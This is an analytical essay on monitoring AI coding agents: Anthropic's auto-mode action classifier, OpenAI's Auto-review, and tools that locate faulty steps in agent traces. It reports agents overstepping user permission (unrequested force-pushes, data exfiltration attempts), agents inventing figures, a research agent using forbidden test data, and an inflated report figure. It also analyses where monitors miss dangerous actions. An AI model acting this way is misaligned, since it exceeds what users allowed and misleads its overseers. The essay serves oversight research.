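Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The most informative set contains 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had allowed.

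| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from employees' sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage checks only the actions that the first stage flagged, so it can remove flags but not add them. These rates imply that it removes about 95% of the false flags and 11% of the correct flags on real overeager actions.

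Using both stages works better than raising the first stage's threshold. The first stage alone has a d′ of about 2.9. With its threshold raised until it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, it would have missed about 41% of the overeager ones, assuming the bell curves of signal detection theory. The two stages together missed 17%, which gives a d′ of about 3.6, so the reasoning seems to help the classifier distinguish dangerous actions from harmless ones.

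But 17% of 52 is only nine misses, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 30%. (The 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of misses, so it may be an average over repeated tests.) Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or it was flagged afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing, and the classifier might do worse on those.

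The rates are also nine months old. Anthropic has since changed the model and given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Anthropic reports that these and other changes reduced the share of synthetic dangerous actions the classifier missed from 12% to 7% in tests by the safety company Apollo Research. It warns that the 7% figure isn't the miss rate on real work.

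### Misreading consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent then tries a force-push, which overwrites the history of the shared code. The user asked for a tidier pull request but said nothing about overwriting history. The classifier also wrongly treated a user's approval of one action as consent to a similar action later in the session.

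Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits. A stricter reading of consent would probably catch more of these actions but also block more of what users want.

According to Anthropic, the current rules say that to clear a block, a user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch to overwrite, so "You can force-push" isn't enough. A specific approval normally covers one action. A user can also set a limit, such as "don't push", which stays in force until a later message lifts it. But the classifier finds the limit by rereading the conversation, so the limit can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation to save space.

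Researchers have started to directly test judgements about whether an agent's action was authorised. The grading rules in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) require the grader to name the instruction that covers each change the agent made, or to state that none does. A question doesn't count as permission, however enthusiastic it sounds. The benchmark in *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) keeps the requested action and the policy the same and varies only the evidence that somebody authorised the action. A checker that blocks every force-push would be right only in the cases where nobody had authorised it.

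The user may not know what a force-push does, but if the software explained it, she could say whether she wanted one.

### Blocks go back to the agent

Auto mode seldom asks the user, though. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way to continue. The user gets a notification and can approve the action from a list of recent blocks, but the agent doesn't normally wait for this. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working rather than stop to ask clarifying questions.

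After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to showing the user approval prompts. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt. In March, if a run had no user to ask, Claude Code ended it when it reached the limit. Now it leaves the action undone and the agent continues.

A false block therefore usually takes one retry instead of a person's time. If false blocks occurred independently on 0.4% of harmless actions, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million sets of three, and 20 in one session would take about 5,000 actions. But they cluster, since an agent that tries nearly the same thing again will probably be blocked again. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. Auto mode largely replaces human review for the actions it covers. The user gets a prompt mainly when the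 classifier keeps blocking the agent, and gets none when the classifier allows a dangerous action.

The classifier's block rate is also weak evidence of how much harm it prevents. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions include a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block, so sessions of that length would produce Gusto's figure even if the classifier never stopped anything dangerous.

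Returning an objection to the agent also works only if the agent responds sensibly. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. The sample makes flags look less effective than they are, because it excluded runs that succeeded because of a flag. A block is also stronger than a flag, since it stops the action whatever the agent does next.

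### If every flag went to a person

If a person decided on every flag instead, the amount of work would depend on the share of actions that are dangerous. Anthropic hasn't published that share, so we'll assume it is 10 in 10,000.

The full pipeline would flag about 8 of the 10 dangerous actions and 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless ones, or about 40. The reviewer would get about 48 flags, and one in six would be right. With the first stage alone, she would get about 859 flags, and 9 of them, or roughly one in 92, would be right.

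At a minute per flag, she needs 48 minutes to review the flags from the full pipeline and over 14 hours to review those from the first stage alone. In the extra 13 and a half hours, she sees only one more dangerous action. Even 14 hours is far less than the 167 hours she would need to read all 10,000 actions.

The next table shows how much this depends on the assumed base rate.

| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Flags from both stages | Right | Flags from first stage alone | Right |
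|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 1 | 851 | 1 |
| 10 | 48 | 8 | 859 | 9 |
| 100 | 123 | 83 | 935 | 93 |

The classifier's error rates are the same in every row, but with both stages the share of flags that are correct rises from about 2% to 68%. If an agent becomes safer, its classifier will therefore look worse, because nearly all the remaining flags will be false.

When faults are common, even a rough checker produces useful flags. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) reports that of 6,973 patches that had passed the original tests for Django, 1,162 (16.7%) were wrong. If a patch checker had the full pipeline's error rates, about 98% of its flags would be right, and with the first stage's error rates, 69% would be. Nobody has shown that a patch checker is that accurate, and judging whether code is correct is probably harder than recognising a dangerous command.

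### When flagging catches more

Flags clearly save time. Whether a reviewer who reads only flagged work also catches more errors than one who reads everything depends on three rates:

- D is the share of faulty items that the checker flags.
- F is the share of those flagged faults that the reviewer catches.
- A is the share of all faults that the reviewer catches when she reads everything.

Reviewing only the flagged actions catches a fraction D × F of the faults, so it catches more than full review when D × F is greater than A.

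The recruiter had 200 rankings a day, four of them wrong, and caught half the errors she looked at. Full review takes her 20 hours and catches two errors, or one every ten hours. Suppose a classifier flags 20 rankings, including three of the four wrong ones. If she reviews only those and still catches half the errors, she finds an average of 1.5 in two hours, or one every 80 minutes. To catch more errors than full review does, she would have to catch over two thirds of the three flagged errors.

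The detection rate D also limits the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer can catch by reading only flagged actions. Auto mode's detection rate is 83%, so a reviewer who catches 90% of dangerous actions by reading everything would do worse by relying on flags. Anthropic acknowledges something similar when it calls the classifier "arguably a regression" for people who carefully check every action.

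Anthropic's testers refused 143 dangerous commands, and the classifier also blocked 137 of them. If the testers had seen only the flagged commands, they would therefore have caught slightly fewer dangerous ones, unless the flags had made them more attentive. They refused 14.6% of the flagged dangerous commands, and refusing just over 15% would have made up the difference.

A reviewer might well pay more attention to flagged work, because a sixth of the actions she reads are dangerous, rather than one in a thousand. She might also learn to dismiss flags, because five out of six are false, and a noisier checker makes this more likely. Using the first stage alone catches more dangerous actions than using both stages only if her hit rate on its 859 flags is at least 89% of her hit rate on the 48 flags from both stages. OpenAI made the same trade-off in an automated code reviewer for its own engineers.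 It accepted a modest loss in the share of errors caught, because people bypass a checker that is slow or noisy.

But if the software can block the action, sending the flag to a person doesn't improve safety. A reviewer who catches 80% of the flagged dangerous actions approves the other 20%, which lowers the total caught from 83% to 66%. She helps by approving the 40 harmless actions that the classifier stopped. Auto mode provides much of that benefit with less human time by letting the agent try another route.

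### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic compared flagged sessions from ordinary work and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions took place in May and June 2026, on accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model scored the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and separately scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm scored 7 or higher counted as serious. Deleting rows from a live customer database would score 7, and leaking a company's entire source code would score 10. Anthropic found a gap between the two groups at every level of severity it tested.

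These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often each mode leads to harm. For example, if the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions (invented figures), serious harm would occur in 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 72 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, which reverses the ranking. The two modes would be equally safe if auto mode sessions were about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions in each mode.

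The rates might plausibly differ because the classifier blocks some harmful actions. If it stops an agent from deleting a database, a safety system may still flag the session for the attempt, so auto mode would have more flagged sessions in which no harm occurred. On the other hand, auto mode sessions may be longer, which would give each one more chances to go wrong and make auto mode look worse than it is.

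Users also chose their own mode, and some manual sessions may have had a broad allow-rule that let commands run without a prompt. If so, the comparison is between auto mode and manual approval as people really use it, not between auto mode and a person who reads each prompt. Anthropic also doesn't give the number of sessions, so readers can't tell how much of the gap could be chance.

The result is still some evidence, because it concerns real harm instead of planted commands and agrees with the tester experiment. A fairer test would randomly assign users to a mode and count serious harm in all their sessions.

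### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar system called Auto-review. Codex normally works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks its network access. It has to request approval to go beyond these limits. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this mode keeps the same sandbox and limits, but a second agent answers the requests instead of the user.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

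| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Auto-review reduces the number of requests the user must answer from 720 to three. In tests on synthetic cases, the second agent refused 90.3% of overeager actions. If it does as well on real ones, seven refusals imply at most about eight dangerous actions among the 720. A base rate of 10 in 10,000 therefore seems a reasonable assumption, at least at OpenAI, although some of the refusals may have been false and any dangerous actions inside the sandbox wouldn't be counted.

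Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved themselves. The 0.9% it refused may not all be false alarms, because, as OpenAI notes, tired users approve commands they don't understand.

The sandbox spares the second agent from reviewing the 93% of actions whose possible damage it already limits. The disadvantage is that a harmful change to files in the permitted folders isn't checked. Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security.

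### How much review a reliability target needs

Auto mode and Auto-review aim to interrupt people as little as possible. An employer may instead start with a required level of reliability and ask how much human review it takes to reach it. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a method for calculating this, called READY. Most of the team works at the AI data company Scale AI.

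They tested it on 750 audits of hospital records. In one type of audit, the agent had to decide whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It gave a verdict and stated how confident it was. Verdicts above a confidence threshold stood, and the rest would go to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of verdicts that stand without review, a is the share of those verdicts that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end with the right verdict. No clinician took part in the experiment. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that h was 90%.

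For each of 16 agents, a threshold was chosen on half the cases and tested on the other half. An agent qualified only if the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for R reached the target of 76%. The table shows five of the agents.

| System | Accuracy without review | Cases needing review | Reliability with review | Lowest h that would still qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 67.7% |
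| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 33.9% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 61.9% | 87.4% | 75.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | Didn't qualify |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more review because its stated confidence is a poorer guide to which verdicts are wrong. Given one right and one wrong verdict at random, Sonnet 5's stated confidence was higher for the right one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4's about 60% (chance would give 50%). By the formula, about 84% of Sonnet 5's unreviewed verdicts were right, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's.

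Choosing cases by confidence also seems to work better than choosing them at random. If clinicians reviewed a random 29.6% of Sonnet 5's verdicts, the formula gives a reliability of about 78%, compared with 85.6% in the test. For GPT-5.4, the figures are about 80% with random review and 82.8% when cases are chosen by confidence. These gains are approximate because the accuracy figures come from the half of the cases used to set the threshold.

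The gap of about ten percentage points between the two systems is imprecise. Both finished well above the target because an agent that states only a few confidence levels allows only a few thresholds. Qwen-3.7-Plus ranked its verdicts better than MiniMax-M3 did but needed nearly twice as much review, because the nearest threshold it could use was far stricter than necessary. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values and reached the target only by sending every case to a clinician. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

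The assumed 90% reviewer accuracy matters more. With GPT-5.4, reviewers need to get at least 80.5% of the escalated cases right, while the people who checked web agents' answers were right 73% to 77% of the time. Clinicians who know the subject may do better, but they receive the cases where the agent's confidence was lowest, which are probably harder than average. Each case also comes with a verdict that may influence the clinicians.

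A target of 76% is also low for a medical audit. To reach 85%, each of the 16 systems had to send more than 90% of its cases to review. No system could exceed 90% accuracy, because reviewers were assumed to be right 90% of the time and the unreviewed verdicts were no more accurate. At these levels of accuracy, routing by confidence saves a lot of work only if the employer accepts many errors.

The confidence score also applies to the whole audit, so it doesn't show which part is likely to be wrong. A clinician who opens an escalated case therefore has to check the baseline the agent used, the time period it searched and the rule it applied.

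## Finding the faulty step automatically

A clinician who opens an escalated audit would save time if software also pointed to the faulty step. Researchers first trained models to do this on mathematics problems, where a solution is a short list of steps and a trained person can tell which one is wrong.

### Paying people to mark steps

A model can learn from whether its final answer was right (outcome supervision) or from a judgement on each step (process supervision). OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared the two on competition mathematics. Paid labellers read solutions written by a language model and marked each step positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative step. They used neutral for ambiguous steps, such as those that were valid but misleading.

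The researchers used these labels to train a process reward model, a language model that takes a problem and a partial solution and estimates the probability that the latest step is correct. Training raises its estimates for steps that people marked as right and lowers them for steps they marked as wrong. The score for a whole solution is the product of the estimates for its steps. If four steps get 0.98 and one gets 0.30, the solution scores about 0.28, and the low estimate shows which step to check.

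When the process reward model picked the best of many attempts at each problem, its pick was right 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a model trained only on final answers.

*Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) puts the total number of labels at 800,000, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or about 11 labels per solution. At an assumed 20 seconds per label, the work would have taken over 4,400 hours.

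Labelling would have taken longer if all the solutions had been chosen at random, as they were for the first 5% of the data. For the rest, software generated several solutions to each problem, and the current process reward model ranked them. People then labelled the most convincing wrong ones, which scored well but ended in the wrong answer. Software can find these without human help by comparing their final answers with the correct ones. Each must contain a mistake that the model rated too highly, so labelling it helps correct the model. Labelling a random solution may be less useful, because it may be correct throughout or wrong in a way the model already detects. In a smaller experiment that used a large model in place of human labellers, random selection needed about 2.6 times as many labels for the same result.

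### Labels without people

*ScalePRM* (2025) describes expert labelling of every step as prohibitively expensive at scale. A common substitute is to have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and count how often it succeeds. If six of eight attempts succeed from step 3 but only one of eight from step 4, step 4 is probably wrong. These labels are noisy because the model sometimes recovers from a mistake or fails after a correct step.

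*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) used this method for models that write software tests. When people inspected 450 of the labels, they kept 404 and corrected 46, or about 10%. The true error rate may be higher, because the inspectors apparently saw each automatic label before judging it, which can make people more likely to accept it (automation bias).

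An agent's actions are harder to label than lines of algebra, because an action such as opening a particular file may be neither right nor wrong. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that researchers therefore have to estimate an action's value from how the run turns out.

### Where an error starts and where it shows

If the manager in Leeds has a ticket for Wednesday, she may not find out until she is at the station on Thursday. The wrong ticket is the symptom, and the origin is step 5, where the agent set the date. A checker that flags the payment page has found a step that did go wrong, but correcting only that page would leave the date unchanged.

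*TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) uses a definition of a failure's origin from earlier work on failed agent runs. A step is a decisive error if replacing it, while keeping every step before it, could have made the run succeed. The origin is the earliest decisive error.

Taken literally, this definition includes some steps that aren't mistakes, since a good enough first step could make almost any failed run succeed. The instructions to labellers are narrower. A step counts as an error only if the agent has settled on a flawed direction, so trying a wrong idea and dropping it doesn't count.

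Two developers labelled 102 failed runs this way and agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They then corrected the labelled step in 30 of the runs and let the agent continue, and all 30 succeeded. The labelled steps therefore mattered, although an earlier step could also have been decisive.

### TRAIL's 841 errors

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), from the AI evaluation company Patronus AI, sets the broader task of finding every error in a trace. Its benchmark has 148 traces, most from an agent answering research questions in the GAIA test set and about 30 from a coding agent. Four people with software experience found 841 errors and sorted them into more than 20 categories, such as invented facts, poor searches and badly formatted output. Labellers spent 30 to 40 minutes on each trace and earned $12.66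 for it, so labelling all 148 once took roughly 86 hours and cost roughly $1,900.

Of the 1,987 recorded actions, 575 (29%) contain at least one error, a far higher rate than in the examples of rare faults. Many of the errors are minor, and 42% are formatting mistakes or failures to follow instructions. The researchers gave the coding agent extra rules, such as limits on output length, partly to provoke mistakes.

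The benchmark has three main measures:

- Category F1 measures how well a checker identifies which kinds of error a trace contains. It combines precision, the share of its reports that are right, with recall, the share of real errors that it reports.
- Location accuracy is the share of the faulty actions that the checker finds.
- Joint accuracy is the share of errors for which it gives both the right action and the right category.

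In 2025, the best of the eight models was Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a joint accuracy of 18% on the research traces and 5% on the coding traces. The coding traces average over 600,000 tokens (word fragments), and three of the models couldn't process them at all. Performance fell as traces got longer.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, October 2026) reports new scores and presents Sauron, a checker developed mainly at Scale AI.

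| Checker | Research: located | Research: located and named | Coding: located | Coding: located and named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one reading (2025) | 55% | 18% | 24% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, one reading | 55% | 22% | 21% | 4% |
| Sauron with GPT-5.6 Sol | 73% | 44% | 43% | 10% |
| Sauron with GPT-5.6 Terra | 77% | 40% | 57% | 7% |

Models that read the whole trace once were hardly better at finding the faulty step in 2026 than in 2025, though small differences in scoring may hide some progress. The method of checking seems to matter more than the model. Sauron costs about $5.70 a trace with GPT-5.6 Sol and about $1.40 with the smaller Terra. Both versions are cheaper than human labellers but don't fully match the human labels used as the standard.

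The joint scores on coding traces understate how useful a checker would be to a reviewer. A checker gets no credit if it finds the right action but labels the error "goal deviation" when the labeller called it something else, even though the reviewer would still be looking in the right place. Scored on location alone, Sauron finds about half the faulty actions in those traces.

### A higher score that measures something else

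*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher joint accuracy on the same traces, 62% for research and 64% for coding. The team works at Deepchecks, which develops evaluation software. But the team calculates location and joint accuracy as shares of the errors the checker reported (precision), whereas Sanayei and colleagues use shares of the errors people had labelled (recall).

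A reviewer needs both numbers to judge a checker. A checker that reported only the error it rated most likely in each trace could get 100% on the Deepchecks measure while missing most of the errors, and one that flagged every action would get 100% for location on the other measure.

Madvil and colleagues' method judges each action separately and then judges the run as a whole. In one trace, an agent had to find two figures in a YouTube video and invented them. The action-by-action check caught the invention and a badly formed tool call, but missed the poor search and the repeated futile attempts, because no single action looked wrong enough. The check of the whole run caught everything except the tool call. A checker that looks at one step at a time will therefore miss some of the errors that people labelled.

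### Checking each claim at its source

Sanayei and colleagues designed Sauron not to rely on the agent's own account. It starts from a list of requirements and divides the work between three parts. An investigator searches the trace and the final state of the files or accounts, a little at a time, and proposes factual claims. A separate verifier looks up each claim's cited source and rejects the claim if the source doesn't support it. The last part accepts a verdict only if verified claims justify it, and attaches those claims as a receipt that a person can read.

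In one task, an agent had to update a report on a user's spending and replied that it had. The saved report listed $1,147 in Amazon purchases, but the account data the agent had retrieved earlier showed $1,832.48. Only a checker that compares the report with the trace can find this discrepancy.

In tests with planted faults, Sauron detected 97% of the faulty runs and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones. This task was much easier than TRAIL's, because Sauron had to decide whether a run met a requirement and the researchers had written the faults themselves. Somebody also has to write the requirements, about 26 per task in Sauron's main test. A good list would help with omissions, but writing it takes some of the time the software saves.

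### How TrajAudit searches a failed run

TrajAudit looks for the step with the earliest decisive error. Its test set is the 102 labelled runs, in which coding agents tried to fix bugs or add features and failed one test. The average run has 52 steps of over 5,500 characters each. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need about three hours to read a run that long in full.

The software works in three stages:

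1. It gives a language model the failed test and its error message, and asks which phase of the work probably went wrong. The model hasn't seen the trace yet.
2. It hides most of the tool results in the trace, keeping only those that contain a code change or a word such as "error" or "exception". This hides the results of about 95% of the steps but leaves the agent's reasoning and actions visible.
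3. A second agent reads the shortened trace with the preliminary diagnosis in mind. It can open any hidden result, and opens about a fifth of them. Then it names a step and explains the failure.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, TrajAudit identified the exact faulty step in 52.0% of the runs and came within three steps of it in 65.7%. The best older method identified the exact step in 30.4%. Both extra stages seem to help, since accuracy fell to 34.3% without the preliminary diagnosis and to 38.2% without the hiding.

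Accuracy depends a lot on where the error lies. Across the language models tested, TrajAudit found 19–26% of the errors in the first fifth of a run but 54–57% of those in the middle. Wang, Xie and Huo attribute this to a lack of contrast in runs that go wrong early. An error halfway through can be compared with the sound steps before it, but when the agent misunderstands the task at the start, every later step is consistent with the misunderstanding, so nothing marks where the run went wrong. The mistake may exist only as a sentence in the agent's plan until much later, when it leads to a visibly wrong edit.

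Most wrong guesses therefore point to a symptom. Of the guesses that missed, 81% were too late, with an average delay of 14.5 steps.

### A run of 60 steps

Suppose a coding agent fails a test after 60 steps. Without help, a reviewer reads from step 1 until she reaches the origin of the failure. With a guess from TrajAudit, she first reads from three steps before the guess to three steps after it, stopping if she finds the origin. If she doesn't find it, she returns to step 1 and reads forward. Assume that every wrong guess is 14 steps after the origin and that she always recognises the origin when she sees it.

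| Origin | Guess | Steps read with the guess | Steps read without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 30 | Step 30 | 4 | 30 |
| Step 30 | Step 44 | 37 | 30 |
| Step 8 | Step 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Step 8 | Step 22 | 15 | 8 |

If the software's guess is right 55% of the time for an error at step 30, a reviewer reads 19 steps on average, instead of the 30 she would read from the start. If it is right 22% of the time for an error at step 8, she reads about 13 instead of 8. The software is least accurate on early errors, but she would find those quickly by reading from the start.

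Since most wrong guesses are too late, she could do better by reading backwards from the guess instead of returning to step 1. She would then reach an origin at step 30 after 15 steps, compared with 37 in the table. Reaching an origin at step 8 would still take 15.

A guess that points to a step after the original error does more harm if the reviewer believes it. If the agent misread the task at step 8 and edited the wrong function at step 22, step 22 looks like a mistake, and the explanation given for flagging it may be convincing. If the reviewer asks the agent to redo the work from there, it repeats 39 steps, possibly with the same misreading, and fails again. She can guard against this by checking whether the flagged step made sense given what the agent believed at the time. If it did, the original error came earlier.

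TrajAudit also needs a failed test before it can locate the faulty step, so it wouldn't have helped with the missing refund, where the code passed its checks. The test set also leaves out ambiguous tasks and runs with several failing tests, both of which are probably harder to diagnose.

### Tracing backwards through a tree

The people who labelled errors for *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also read backwards. They began with the failed test, found the step that had produced the failure, and asked what earlier decision had led to that step. They repeated this until they reached a point with no errors before it.

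CodeTracer makes such a search easier by turning the trace into a tree. A step where the agent only looks at something, such as a file, stays under the current state of the project, while a step where it changes something, such as a line of code, leads to a new state. Each part of the tree has a short summary of what the agent intended and what happened. A language model searches the tree for the stage where the run went wrong, then for the steps in that stage that contributed to the failure.

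Across three language models, CodeTracer identified faulty steps with an F1 of 46–48%, compared with 16–19% when the same models read the plain record. Most of the improvement came from the tree. Precision was 40–45%, so more than half of the flagged steps were ones that people had not labelled as faulty. Recall was 49–55%. On the hardest runs, F1 dropped to about 40%.

Li and colleagues also gave the diagnosis to the agent as a hint and let it try the failed task again. More runs succeeded with every model they tried, although a second attempt can succeed by luck. An imperfect guess may be more useful to an agent that can easily try again than to a person who has to read the surrounding steps to check it.

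### The kind of failure and the step

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *VERSE*, tested how much a model can infer from reading a trace. The team, from MIT and Amazon, was developing software to improve an agent's instructions and tools, and needed reliable diagnoses of the agent's failures. They took successful coding runs, changed one step in each, and kept 1,354 that then failed, so they knew which step was faulty in each run.

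A language model that read these traces included the right kind of fault among its suggestions 98.7% of the time. It named the exact step 36.9% of the time and came within one step 57.3% of the time. The researchers conclude that reading a trace reveals the kind of failure far more reliably than its location.

The gap between 98.7% and 36.9% overstates how much better the model was at naming the kind of fault than at finding the step. The model could suggest several kinds and gave 2.9 on average, and its first choice was right 62.0% of the time. When the planted fault was a deletion, the model often named the step just after it, which would be good enough for a reviewer. Counting those answers as correct raises the 36.9% to 57%. Guessing the kind is also easier to begin with, because there are far fewer kinds of fault than steps.

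Real failures give stronger evidence that the faulty step is hard to find. On 208 failed runs from CodeTracer's collection, the model's first choice was correct only 22.6% of the time, judged by people's labels. A random choice would have been correct 9.7% of the time.

### Replaying the steps

A model can test a guess by rerunning the steps. In a replay, the software starts with a fresh copy of the project as it was before the run and repeats the agent's recorded commands and edits in order. It runs each command again, so the results come from the project, not the old record. In the team's study, the agent then continued on its own until it stopped, and the original tests showed whether the outcome was the same.

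Wang, Ge and colleagues use replay in three ways. They first repeat the whole run to see whether the failure happens again, since some failures happen by chance. They then remove or replace a particular step and replay the rest. If the run now succeeds, that is good evidence that the step contributed to the failure. They also look for the smallest set of steps that still produces the failure, so reviewers have less to read.

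One failed run had 103 steps and failed 14 tests. A model proposed keeping only 8 of the steps, then a set of 12, but the software rejected both sets because each reproduced only 5 of the 14 failures. Another set of 12 reproduced all 14. Across 298 failed runs, this method cut the median length from 129 steps to 8. A repair counted only if it worked twice. Changing one suspected step repaired 50.3% of the failed runs, and allowing up to five changes raised this to 67.1%.

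A small piece of theory explains why replay can achieve what rereading can't. Suppose a tool call failed either because of a timeout or because of wrong arguments, and each cause needs a different repair. Let λ be the probability of a timeout before anyone looks at the evidence. Let β measure how similar the trace would look under the two causes, from 0 (the trace settles the question) to 1 (it doesn't help at all). However often somebody rereads the trace, the chance of choosing the wrong repair is at least:

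λ(1 − λ)β²

If the two causes are equally likely and β is 0.8, the minimum error rate is 16%. A replay adds new evidence. If the overlap between the two causes is ρ in each of n replays, the best possible judge is wrong at most ½ × β × ρⁿ of the time. With β still at 0.8 and ρ at 0.5, three replays lower this limit to 5%.

The benefit varied in practice. When the team took one version of its system and removed the tools that run and test proposed changes, the improved agent solved almost as many tasks (37.7%, compared with 38.0% with the tools). But the tests were needed to expose bad diagnoses. Of the failed tasks that the system expected a change to fix, only about one in ten passed in the next round.

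Replay is less useful for finding an omission. If the agent never wrote the code for refunds, a short set of steps may reproduce the failure, but the missing step can't be among them. Replay also needs a project that the software can reset and a test of success, and coding tasks often have both. The manager in Leeds could ask software to repeat the search for trains, but the fares may have changed since, and repeating the payment would buy her a second ticket.

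## Human reviewers working with an AI auditor

Researchers have mostly scored automatic checkers against labels that people had already made. This shows whether a checker points to the right step, but not whether a person who reads its output catches more errors. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) also tested human reviewers, asking eight machine-learning researchers to find the errors in a research paper written by AI agents.

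DiscoveryAgent, developed mainly at Stanford, is a system for long research projects. After every query it saves a checkpoint with the agents' conversations and the results so far, and it keeps earlier versions of the code. A separate AI system, the audit agent, can search all of this, though the version the reviewers used couldn't change anything. A reviewer can ask the audit agent where a number in the paper came from or why the research agent ran a particular analysis.

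### Thirty-six planted errors

The paper described a project on predicting how mutations affect proteins. Language models proposed 75 false statements to insert. The team discarded the easy ones, the duplicates and those a reviewer would almost never find in an hour. The remaining 36 misrepresented the code or the agent's records.

The team randomly assigned four people to each of two groups. Each person had one self-timed hour to list errors as if reviewing the paper for a conference. The code group had the paper and the code. They could search the code for keywords but couldn't use AI tools. The audit group had the same material plus the checkpoints and an audit agent.

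| | Code group | Audit group |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 (4.8%) | 14 (42.4%) |
| Other findings | 20 | 19 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The paper's "14x more valid errors" and its ninefold figure describe the same result, 14 findings that matched a planted error in the audit group and one in the other group. The first figure compares the average number of matches per person, 3.50 and 0.25. The second compares the share of findings that matched, 42.4% and 4.8%. It is lower because the audit group also reported 1.57 times as many findings (1.57 × 8.9 = 14).

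The 14-fold difference is unreliable because the code group found only one planted error. If it had found two, the difference would have been sevenfold. The groups were also small. Even if everyone in one group had outperformed everyone in the other, chance alone would produce that result in about one of every 35 random assignments.

Both groups missed most of the 36 errors. The average person in the audit group found about 10% of them, and the group's four members together missed at least 22.

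The researchers did not count false findings. A language model judged whether each finding matched a planted error, and the researchers settled two doubtful cases by hand. The 39 unmatched findings could be false alarms or genuine flaws in the agent's work. Some are probably genuine flaws, because an audit agent also discovered that the research agent had downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid. People in both groups reported about five unmatched findings each, so using the audit agent doesn't seem to have led people to report many more false errors. When the audit agent reported a statistical inconsistency to one participant, the participant pointed to contrary evidence in a figure, and the agent withdrew the claim.

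### What the comparison isolates

The audit group had AI help and the agent's full records, while the code group had neither, so the study measures their combined effect. It can't show that audit agents are better than an ordinary coding assistant with access to the paper and code, which many reviewers would otherwise use. Some planted errors may have contradicted only the checkpoints, in which case the code group could not have confirmed them. A third group with the paper, the code and an ordinary AI assistant would help separate these explanations.

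An automated test by the same team suggests that the records help an AI auditor a lot. The team took 50 claims from a research agent's report, falsified 25 and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to identify the false ones. It achieved an F1 of 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's records, compared with 0.268 when it had only the report. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) similarly reports that AI auditors were close to chance when they read only the paper and did much better with logs and code. Neither test shows how much the checkpoints help an auditor that already has the code.

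How a system organises its records also affects whether auditors catch problems. Queen and colleagues gave auditors the records of two other research systems. In one, a report inflated a data-coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits caught this, because the summary pointed to another file for the true value instead of stating it. In the other, a report dropped a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed the omission because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

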